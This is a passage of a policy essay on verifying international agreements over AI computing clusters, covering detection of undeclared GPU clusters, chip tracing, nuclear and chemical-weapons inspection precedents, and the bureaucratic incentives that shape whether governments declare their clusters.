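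An inspected state needs proof that a device collects only what the agreement allows, a general requirement that Vaynman calls "demonstrable control." To provide that proof, the inspectors may have to explain how the device works, and a host that fully understands the device may find it easier to deceive.

Nuclear scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. They place an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. The detector measures the object in detail, but the barrier shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later built others. Inspectors have not yet used one to verify warheads under a treaty.

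A device at an AI cluster might report, for example, whether a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP. Limiting how much data the device can send is a strong defense against model theft. At 1,000 bytes a day, copying a 700-gigabyte model would take nearly two million years. Small secrets are harder to protect, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and prevent inspectors from adding new ones.

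Inspectors would mainly worry that a host could show such a device a harmless program while the chips ran another. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else, might solve this. Daley suggests chips that certify how an operator has used them while keeping the training process secret. But zero-knowledge proofs for large training runs still take far more computation than the training itself, and inspectors could trust a chip's certificates only if they trusted the chip. Harack and colleagues' estimate that data center verification needs a few years of serious work therefore depends on engineering that nobody has finished.

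A neutral data center would check a sample of the work. The host would regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights, along with the code and data for the next stretch of training. The inspectors would later pick some stretches at random. The center's computers would repeat each one and report only whether the result matched the host's next snapshot. Repeating 1% of the work of a 20,000-chip cluster would take about 200 chips. If the host had lied about a tenth of the stretches, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one lie.

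Every snapshot is a complete copy of the model, so the center would eventually hold the most valuable models of every participating state. One corrupt technician there could do more harm than a team of inspectors at a single site. Wiping the computers after each check helps only if the host trusts whoever does the wiping. A codebreaking agency is unlikely to send its models and intercepted messages to a foreign building on those terms.

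A sealed room on the host's premises might be more acceptable. The host would control the walls and the cables, both sides would examine the computers before installation, and neither side could enter alone. The secrets would stay in the country, but each large site would need its own room, and the inspectors would have to trust equipment that was surrounded by the host's staff most of the time.

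## Whether a rival's declaration could be checked

Sealed rooms and jointly examined monitors work only for clusters that a state has declared. If a rival leaves its most important clusters off the register, a ministry that declared its own in exchange has revealed its secrets and received a misleading list.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American institute RAND, treats the search for undeclared clusters as separate from checking declared ones. It points out that a state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker. Good monitors inside declared data centers are therefore of little use if undeclared clusters are easy to hide. The same problem arises if sensitive sites get lighter checks.

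### What an undeclared cluster could produce

The harm from an omission depends first on its size. At 40% utilisation, the usual formula for training computation gives these results:

| Undeclared H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 29 days |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Nearly 10 months |

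The clusters in the lower rows are small by the standards of the leading companies. Outside estimates put the training compute for Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need four years to do that much computation, and one of 1,000 would need forty.

The leading companies have also bought far more chips since then. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to *Data centers*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. The hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 27 years to do the same. If the trend in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* continues, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by about the end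 of 2027.

A government that mainly fears losing a race at the frontier can therefore tolerate a few omissions of this size. It could not tolerate them under the MIRI draft, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed that limit every month, while everyone who complied stayed below it. Better algorithms would make the problem worse. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then three years from now 1,000 chips could do what takes 8,000 today.

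Training is only one use of an AI cluster. A planner may worry more about a hidden cluster that runs finished models to search for flaws in military networks, and its yearly FLOP total is a poor measure of that danger.

### Which sizes a rival could find

Scher and colleagues judge that data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They say it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are easy to find. They expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, yet their register starts at 16. They give no probabilities for these judgments.

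*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), from the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, gives a separate estimate that clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them. Smaller clusters are much harder to find. The estimate is based on cooling equipment, which distinguishes a data center from other buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Judgement of Scher and colleagues | What would show from outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten |
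|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | A very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant beside a small building |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Air-cooled units like those of hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers would be unusual for a building that size.

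The figure of 10,000 comes from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Like Scher and colleagues, they want strict limits on AI, so neither group had an obvious reason to exaggerate how easily a state could break them.

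Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in that case, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They call this range very uncertain, and no experiment supports it.

Estimates in H100-equivalents will also go out of date as chips become more efficient, because satellites and power companies detect megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 megawatts and the yearly growth in chips' work per watt as a factor of about 1.6. At that rate, a cluster equal to 10,000 H100s would draw 13 megawatts with H100s but only about 3 with chips three years newer, and Clymer's program missed a site of that size.

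Public research also helps in judging how much a rival could see. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database of data centers covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in late 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on big sites and has no spies or inspectors. It does suggest that a government checking a rival's declaration would have to do a good deal more than read permits and buy satellite pictures.

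Finding a data center also does not reveal who uses it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that outsiders may not know the user even after a perfect analysis of the site.

### Following the chips

Sales records can reveal clusters that satellites cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to reduce the untraced 4.5 million to about a million, which they use as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

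The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its scenario Plan A imagines the United States and China jointly controlling AI chips, and it estimates that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough for thirty clusters of 10,000. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, commenters cite a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. These forecasts are about an imagined agreement, so they mainly show that a small percentage of missing chips can amount to a lot of computing power.

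Random sampling could expose a cluster too small for a satellite to identify. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose sales records show that a country has a million chips, and it has hidden 10,000 of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see each chip, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that the country can't show them. If it has hidden only 1,000, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 serial numbers to get back to 95%, which would be a lot of work.

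This method needs a complete list of chips to sample from. American officials can ask NVIDIA for its sales records, but they would need Beijing's help to see Huawei's. Smuggled chips are missing from the buyer's side of the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China would also have to account for chips that had genuinely broken or changed hands before the agreement began.

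### Six layers of checking

No single method is reliable enough, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. They drew on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. This is how each layer would deal with undeclared clusters:

| Layer | How it would expose or disable a hidden cluster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | Researchers keep breaking such features, and millions of older chips may need replacing |
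| Network monitors, with chip tracing | Inspectors follow samples of chips from the factory onwards | Chips sold before the agreement |
| Physical sensors, with locked servers | Servers refuse forbidden work and resist tampering | Nobody has yet built the full system |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report the cluster | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff contradict each other or the declaration | Staff may lie well |
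| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources and intercept messages | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The last three layers could start soon because they need no new technology, but the first three need years of development. In the second and third rows, the monitors and sensors cover only declared clusters, so chip tracing and locked servers have to cover the hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues count satellite pictures, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to the six layers, because a determined state could get around them or because they cover only part of the job. They are still useful in combination with the layers. If a supplier's records showed that a ministry had bought 5,000 chips but the register listed only 3,000, analysts could look for a building with unexplained power use, ask former staff about it and then request an inspection.

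Without such leads, inspectors would have too many buildings to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. If a country had 3,000 plausible buildings and inspectors visited 60 at random, they would have a 2% chance of reaching the right one. If an informant narrowed the list to 100 buildings, the chance would be 60%.

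An informant is more likely to expose a secret project if more people know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If each person in a secret project of that size had a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 44%. With 29 people, it would be about 6%. A military project might be less likely to leak than these figures suggest, because its staff have passed security checks and could go to prison for talking. Fewer people would also know about a project if AI systems took over some of the engineering work.

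Detection methods work better together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has a 30% chance of exposure through supply records, 10% through satellites, 20% through informants and 30% through other intelligence. If these chances are independent, the overall chance is about 65%. A state that works to defeat one method will probably work to defeat the others, so the real figure would be lower. Nobody has tested any of these percentages on a hidden AI cluster, and the best substitute is the record of states that declared other secret stocks.

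### The plutonium missing from the American account

In February 1996 the US Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, an account of all 111.4 tonnes of plutonium the government had made or acquired since 1944. After the department subtracted what the country had used in bombs and tests, lost in waste or otherwise disposed of, its records showed 2.8 tonnes more than it had in storage. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms, so the difference would have been enough for more than 450 such bombs.

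The department attributed the difference to poor early measurements, to reactor output that it had calculated instead of weighed, and to plutonium stuck in pipes and equipment. It reported no sign of theft. An update in 2012 reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes. The explanations are plausible, and a government hiding a secret stock would have had little reason to publish a gap that it could have concealed. But no foreign inspectors checked the account, and a suspicious rival could not have told from the published figures whether the missing plutonium was stuck in equipment or had been hidden.

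The gap was about 2.5% of everything the United States had acquired. The same percentage of a million H100-equivalents would be 25,000, which could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Chips should be easier to account for, because they come in whole units with serial numbers and do not stick to pipes. But if operators had thrown away 2% of their chips without keeping records, inspectors could infer very little from a missing chip, and the sampling described above could no longer expose a hidden 0.1%. Certified destruction, which the MIRI draft requires, would solve this for chips that break after the agreement starts but not for those that broke before.

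### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried away the last of the declared stock by June 2014.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, soon doubted the list. They found traces of nerve agents at a military research site where Syria had declared none. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration, for example to add a plant that had made the poison ricin. By late 2024 the OPCW's team had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. International investigators had also concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than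 100 sites might have links to the program, far more than Assad had declared.

The OPCW's inspectors soon found that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not establish what was missing. They had one advantage over inspectors of AI clusters, because nerve agents leave residues that a laboratory can identify long afterwards, whereas inspectors could learn little from a former server room about what the servers had computed. But the OPCW's staff worked in the middle of a civil war, while inspectors in China or the United States could at least travel safely.

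Exposure also did Assad little harm. Russia protected him in the UN Security Council, and the OPCW did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. A ministry deciding whether to omit a cluster would want to know both how likely discovery is and how its rivals would respond.

### How inspectors came to trust South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium, without saying that the uranium had been in bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in March 1993.

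The inspectors faced a discrepancy like the American one, because the amount of uranium-235 that had gone into the enrichment plant did not match the amount that had come out. They worked through years of operating records, interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites. The government promised access at any time and place, "within reason". The agency eventually found that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the declaration, and it found no sign that a weapons program remained. Only in 2010 did it reach the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

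South Africa is the most encouraging of the three cases, but it had unusual reasons to cooperate. It had already given up its nuclear weapons and wanted other governments to believe it. Officials had destroyed many documents about the weapons but kept the production records that inspectors needed. A ministry that still relied on its secret clusters would be much less open.

A ministry that might one day declare its clusters and wants its rivals to believe the list should already be recording every chip it buys, moves or scraps. Its rivals would have to do the same, but a government that plans to leave something out of its declaration has good reason to keep poor records.

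### Declare, keep a reserve or refuse

A ministry can declare everything, join the agreement but keep some clusters off the register, or refuse to take part. The choice depends on d, the chance that an omission comes to light. Keeping a reserve pays if:

(1 − d) × R > d × L

R is the value of a cluster that stays secret, and L is the loss if it is exposed, such as from sanctions or the rival's own withdrawal. With made-up values of 30 for R and 20 for L, hiding the cluster is worthwhile only while d, the chance of detection, is below 60%. The 11% detection rate per 90 days in the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model compounds to about 61% over two years.

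Suppose the ministry can also refuse to declare, and that keeping all its clusters secret is worth 50 to it if the rival does not find them. The rival's declaration is worth 80 to the ministry if any omission is certain to be detected, and proportionally less as the chance of detection, d, falls. For simplicity, assume that d is the same for both sides, with or without an agreement.

| Chance of detection | Declare everything | Keep a reserve | Refuse |
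|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 33 | 45 |
| 40% | 32 | 42 | 30 |
| 80% | 64 | 54 | 10 |

The ministry refuses to declare when the chance of detection is below 25%, declares all its clusters when it is above 60%, and keeps a reserve hidden in between. Better detection encourages declaration because it makes the rival's list more trustworthy. It also makes the ministry's own secrets less valuable, since the rival would probably discover them anyway. In the table, the value of refusing falls from 45 to 10. A ministry that pays for better satellites and chip tracing to watch its rival should expect the rival to develop the same tools.

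The table somewhat understates the appeal of refusing, because a rival without inspectors would find fewer clusters. It also assumes that exposure has consequences. If L were zero, as it nearly was for Assad, holding back a reserve would be better than declaring everything at any detection rate below 100%.

Officials would also have to guess how likely a hidden cluster is to be found. An intelligence agency that can find small clusters usually conceals its methods, and its rivals may then underestimate the risk of being caught and cheat. If the agency proved its ability by exposing a cluster, rivals would hide the next one more carefully.

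Larger clusters are easier to detect, so a ministry could declare some of its clusters and conceal others. It would probably declare a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which its rivals can see, and be most tempted to omit a site of 500. Negotiators could respond by starting the register at around 10,000, where they have some hope of catching an omission. That threshold might be enough for governments that only want warning of a rival's largest projects, but it would be too high for a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because much smaller clusters could do that much computation within weeks.

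The hardest case is a pair of countries with different chances of being caught. Suppose an open country has a 70% chance of exposure, because its press and courts reveal a great deal, while its closed rival has a 20% chance. With the same values as before:

| | Declare everything | Keep a reserve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| Closed country | 56 | 76 | 40 |

The closed country would gladly sign and leave some clusters undeclared. The open country would gain almost nothing from signing, because it would be exchanging an honest list for one it could not trust. To make the deal worthwhile, the open country's negotiators would need better ways to detect the closed country's omissions, such as access to sales records from that country's chip makers, before handing over their own list.

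## Who inside a government decides

The previous calculations treated a ministry as if it chose for the whole country. But a declaration that benefits the state may harm its codebreaking agency, and the agency may have enough influence to block the agreement.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularised this view of government in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that analysts miss a lot when they treat a government as one person weighing pros and cons. Organisations follow their own routines. For example, Soviet units shipped missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but then laid out the launch sites much as they did at home, so American analysts recognised the pattern in photographs. Decisions also result from bargaining among officials, whose views depend partly on the departments they run.

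For a register of AI clusters, the difference between the two interests can be written as a condition. Let B be the value to the whole state of seeing a rival's declaration, s the share of that value that reaches a particular agency, C the cost to the agency of declaring its own clusters, and X whatever the government offers it in return. The agency will support the register if:

s × B + X > C

With made-up values of 100 for B, 20% for s and 40 for C, the state gains 60 and the agency loses 20. The government could win the agency over with a larger budget or an exemption worth more than 20. Some of the agency's cost may not be a cost to the state. If embarrassment and lost independence make up 25 of the 40, the state gains 85 rather than 60.

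Critics of Allison, such as Stephen Krasner, replied that a president appoints department heads and can overrule them. But a president who wants to know how much harm a declaration would do has to ask the agency, which can give as high an estimate as it likes.

### Why officials classify too much

In work published in 1922, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that officials everywhere try to keep what they know secret because secrecy shields them from criticism. He accepted that some work needs secrecy. But in the passage translated in *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (Harper's, 2009), he calls the "official secret" an invention of bureaucracy that officials defend far beyond the work that needs it. He says they defend it even against their own parliaments, because a badly informed parliament cannot challenge them.

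A commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found similar habits in the United States. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) counted some two million federal officials and another million people in industry who could classify information. They did so about 3.6 million times in 1995, including nearly 400,000 times at the Top Secret level. The commission called for zero tolerance of leaks of truly sensitive information, but found that accountability for the decision to classify "barely exists" and that agencies had few incentives to declassify.

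An officer who approves a register entry may lose their career if a rival later uses the entry to sabotage the site. If the officer refuses and the state loses a useful agreement, nobody is likely to trace the loss to that refusal. Since approval brings the officer no reward, even a 1% chance of disaster is a good reason to refuse.

The commission proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the benefits of disclosure and to leave information unclassified when they had significant doubt about the need to classify it. This would have given them grounds for refusing to classify. Twenty years later, according to hearing testimony published by Unredacted, the government had not carried out most of the commission's recommendations.

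Secrets also give an agency something to trade. Moynihan's 1998 book *Secrecy* compares the government to a market in which departments exchange their secrets only for those of others (quoted by AFIO, an association of former American intelligence officers, 1999). He told senators in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997) that he wanted a culture in which power no longer came mainly from withholding information. An agency that put its clusters on a register would lose some of its bargaining power even if the register were never made public.

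An agency that declares its chips might also lose money. Suppose it owns 5,000 H100-equivalents, which cost about $155 million at 2025 prices, and uses them only a fifth of the time. Once the finance ministry sees the declaration and asks how much the chips are used, it may refuse to buy more or tell the agency to share the ones it has. The MIRI draft's requirement to consolidate chips would add to this worry, because an agency that moves its chips into another department's building no longer fully controls them.

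Declaring clusters can expose an agency to domestic oversight. A legislature that has to approve an agreement will probably ask what it covers and what the clusters are for. An agency that runs its AI tools on citizens' messages may fear those questions more than anything a foreign analyst could learn from a chip count.

An agency may still be right to object. A small cluster's address can help an attacker, and the commission itself said that some secrecy saves lives. But an agency will give the same reason whether it is protecting the country or itself, so a head of government will find it hard to tell which it is doing.

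### Compartments and the missing inventory

Some governments could not fill in an accurate register even if every agency agreed to it. Intelligence and weapons programs divide their secrets into compartments, and people cleared for one compartment may not know another exists. In 2010 James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, told the *Washington Post* that only God could see all of the department's special access programs, its most tightly held projects. The Pentagon also has trouble counting ordinary property, which is one reason it failed each of its first seven department-wide financial audits, from 2018 to 2024.

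A state that intends to be honest could still submit an incomplete list. If 20 compartments each have an independent 5% chance of leaving out a cluster by mistake, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. A rival that finds the missing cluster cannot easily tell whether the omission was a mistake or cheating.

A state could produce a better declaration by giving a small office under the head of government the right to count chips in every compartment. But one spy in that office could steal the whole list, along with details of the projects using the chips. Compartments exist to prevent this, so the officials who run them would have a reasonable argument against the office.

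Under American law, the secretary of defense can exempt certain special access programs from normal reporting to Congress, so that only the senior members of a few committees hear about them. If such a program had a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, China would receive an entry under the MIRI draft for a site that most members of Congress had never heard of. The program's managers know that Congress would be unlikely to accept this for long.

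### Planners and analysts who want the data

Other officials have good reasons to want a register. A planner deciding how much computing to buy needs an estimate of what the other side has. American commanders supported New START largely because it gave them the equivalent information about missiles.

Intelligence analysts could check their sources against verified entries in the register. Suppose a genuine informant names the right chip type at a site 90% of the time and a fraud does so 30% of the time. If an agency starts with even odds that an informant is genuine and then finds that three of the informant's old reports match the register, it can be about 96% confident that the informant is genuine. The reports must predate the declaration, because a rival knows its own entries and could give them to a double agent to make the agent seem well informed.

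Analysts could also check their other methods against the verified chip counts. If their estimates from satellite pictures were twice those counts, they could correct their estimates for undeclared sites and for countries outside the agreement. The rival would be checking its own spies and satellites too, so an agency's counterintelligence staff might oppose an exchange that its analysts wanted.

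Declared data is also easier to use in public. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that a government can share information from treaty monitoring with allies and adversaries without revealing its own sources. They say information from the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air, was critical to the American response to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. An intelligence agency that learns of a hidden cluster from an informant may have to stay silent to protect that person, whereas diplomats can immediately raise a discrepancy that inspectors find.

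Officials can support the same agreement for conflicting reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes people who want fewer weapons, people who want to make a surprise attack less tempting, and people who want their own side to gain an advantage. It argues that the Nixon administration built support for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by serving all three aims. A chip register might attract a similar coalition in Washington, with one official hoping it will lead to limits on training, another wanting fewer surprises, and a third expecting China to reveal more than the United States does. The coalition could break up if Chinese negotiators heard the third official's argument.

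### Intelligence agencies on both sides of the register

An intelligence agency would probably own clusters that the register covered and also lead the search for clusters that a rival had left off. Leading the search gives the agency a reason to support the agreement, because the work would bring it money, staff and attention from the head of government, and the rival's declaration would narrow the search.

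Before signing an agreement on AI clusters, a government will ask its intelligence agencies whether they could catch a rival that cheated. An agency that runs its own data center may give a distorted answer. If it does not want foreign inspectors there, it can say that detection would be too unreliable, and few people outside the agency know enough about its methods to disagree. It could also promise too much if it expected a large budget for monitoring and an exemption for its own sites.

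American intelligence agencies have had this kind of influence for decades. Coe and Vaynman cite an article from the intelligence agencies' internal journal that describes the Director of Central Intelligence as influential in arms control decisions with an intelligence dimension, including any that involve verification. The agencies also advise Congress on the benefits and drawbacks of inspections. Time reported that the CIA's director, John McCone, testified in favour of the test ban treaty in 1963. In 1987, however, the agency advised against missile inspections.

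Disagreements can arise within a department as well as between departments. In 1984, when the United States was drafting its proposal for inspections of chemical weapons sites, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, opposed this. According to the CIA record that Coe and Vaynman quote, they did not think the country should propose something that it could not itself accept. The Pentagon's civilian and military leaders therefore disagreed, and the department had no single position.

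Coe and Vaynman doubt that such quarrels explain much about arms control. In their view, hawks and doves in Washington disagreed mainly about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections had exposed no secrets, the government could have adopted whatever level of monitoring its most suspicious officials wanted. This argument is strong for disputes over detection rates but weaker when an agency is hiding something from its own government. Some of the best evidence of such concealment comes from their research on the Soviet Union.

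A government can reduce the conflict of interest by asking a different body to judge whether a rival is complying. That body would still need the agency's intelligence, but the officials interpreting it would have no clusters of their own.

### Keeping Soviet weapons data from Soviet diplomats

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in November 1969. Vladimir Semenov, who had been a deputy foreign minister for a decade, led the Soviet delegation. At one session he became confused about whether the American Minuteman missile was larger than the Soviet SS-9, which was far bigger. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the delegation's senior officer, interrupted to correct him.

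Ogarkov later urged a senior American delegate to stop discussing Soviet weapons in such detail. "Such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues," he said, according to Allison's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (1974). The Americans already had estimates of the SS-9, so Ogarkov was protecting the information from civilians on his own side.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than twenty years, gave a similar account at a 1994 conference. He said that he and his friends in the Foreign Ministry had not known Soviet military doctrine and had learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. In the negotiations, he said, the Americans offered figures for Soviet weapons and the Soviet side said yes or no, sometimes with a correction. Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (1994) records his remarks, including his admission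 that he was exaggerating in places. In another transcript held by the National Security Archive, a Soviet ambassador recalls getting orders not to compromise on an issue but not being told what Moscow really wanted.

Dobrynin thought this ignorance had made Soviet diplomacy rigid. The diplomats could insist on equal numbers of missiles, but they repeated the same answers because they did not know which concessions would do the military little harm. A foreign ministry negotiating over AI clusters without knowing what its intelligence agencies own would have the same trouble. It might give away an exemption the agencies needed, or fight for one they did not care about.

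For the Soviet generals, a data exchange would also have changed who held power in Moscow. Egel and Vaynman write that Soviet leaders feared openness partly because it might make their own people doubt the system. Eduard Shevardnadze, foreign minister in the late 1980s, wrote in his memoirs that resistance to inspections was mainly meant to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. Coe and Vaynman take him to mean weaknesses that threatened some Soviet leaders' positions. They add that inspections could give Mikhail Gorbachev more control over the military and its factories.

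Shevardnadze was arguing against the generals at the time, so he had an interest in describing their motives unkindly. But the episode suggests that a head of government may like a register for a domestic reason, since an agency that must report its chips abroad every 90 days must first report them to its own government.

### What the Joint Chiefs asked for in 1963

The American military's support for the 1963 test ban treaty shows how a government can win over reluctant military leaders. In June 1963, the Joint Chiefs judged a complete ban on nuclear tests incompatible with national security unless it provided adequate on-site verification and let undetectably small tests continue. The *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963) on their views explains that a ban that still allowed underground tests removed the need for on-site checks.

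President Kennedy still worried about the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 9 July 1963, shortly before his negotiator left for Moscow, he said privately that if the Chiefs met and formally called the test ban treaty a threat, their position would leak during the talks. He preferred to let them testify freely after the administration had made its case. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library released the recording in 2007 (*John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording on Nuclear Test Ban*).

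The Chiefs gave their formal view on 12 August, a week after the treaty's signature. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets four conditions for a limited ban:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important lead in nuclear technology that the treaty would stop the United States from overcoming.
- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously harm the balance of military power.
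- The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay.
- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

The treaty did not fully meet the first condition, because the Chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful bombs and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. They accepted this because they had never considered such bombs important, and because the treaty might divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

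They also wanted four safeguards: a vigorous program of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity. They worried most that the treaty would make the West complacent. Kennedy promised Senate leaders that he would carry out the safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

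The safeguards were X in the condition at the start of this section. They gave the military and the laboratories years of funded work, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty. A defense ministry might similarly support a chip register in return for money to build more clusters, spare capacity in case the agreement collapsed, and better intelligence on its rival. People who wanted the register to slow the race would find those concessions hard to accept.

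Under the second condition, the Chiefs required only that an undetected violation would make little difference, not that the United States catch every one. A register meant to give warning of the largest projects could meet that condition despite a few small omissions, but a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP could not.

The third condition would be harder to meet for clusters than for tests. A country could start testing again after withdrawing from the test ban, but if it withdrew from a register it could only stop sending updates, and its rival would still have its clusters' addresses.

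### Publishing the American warhead total

The United States has switched several times between publishing the size of its nuclear stockpile and keeping it secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Defense and Energy Departments have to agree before anyone can declassify the figure, and the president decides if they disagree. Either department can therefore delay publication unless the White House intervenes.

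| Date | Decision | Department |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Published 5,113 warheads, the total for September 2009 | Defense, in support of the State Department's diplomacy at a nuclear treaty conference |
| 2018 | Published 3,822, for September 2017 | Defense |
| April 2019 | Refused to publish the 2018 total | Energy sent the letter, but the Federation of American Scientists attributed the decision to Defense |
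| October 2021 | Published 3,750, for September 2020 | State |
| July 2024 | Published 3,748, for September 2023 | Energy's nuclear weapons agency |

The clearest split came in 2019, when the Defense Department apparently blocked the kind of figure it had released the year before. The government gave no reason in its letter. The refusal protected little, since anyone could have closely estimated the figure from the previous year's total. It may have been a bargaining position towards Russia and China, which publish no comparable figures, or the habit that Moynihan described.

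The Defense Department made the 2010 release, so it does not always favour secrecy. Less is publicly known about who argued for and against that first release. President Obama had made nuclear disarmament a personal cause, and his diplomats wanted something to show other countries at the conference. When the White House cared less, the outcome depended more on which department could block a release.

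The same administration was slower to release New START data, although Reif and Estanislau pointed out that the treaty did not stop the United States from publishing details of its own forces. It began publishing summary totals later in 2011.

A chip count would be harder to release than a warhead count in one respect. Two departments control the warhead figure, but every agency that owned military AI clusters would have to agree to release a national total for them. If ten agencies each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would agree would be about 35%.

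### Who knows what in a commercial cloud

When an agency rents its computing from a company, no single organisation may know enough to fill in a complete declaration.

| | Company | Agency that rents the chips | Office that files the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address, chip types and total number | Knows | May know only the capacity it pays for | Depends on the other two |
| How busy the chips are | Knows | Knows for its own share | Does not know |
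| What the work is | Often cannot tell, if the agency holds the encryption keys | Knows | Does not know |
| Who the other customers are | Knows | Does not know | Depends on the company |

Knowledge is divided within the company too. The engineers who run a classified facility have security clearances, but the lawyers who file the company's regulatory reports may not, so they might leave the facility out without realising it.

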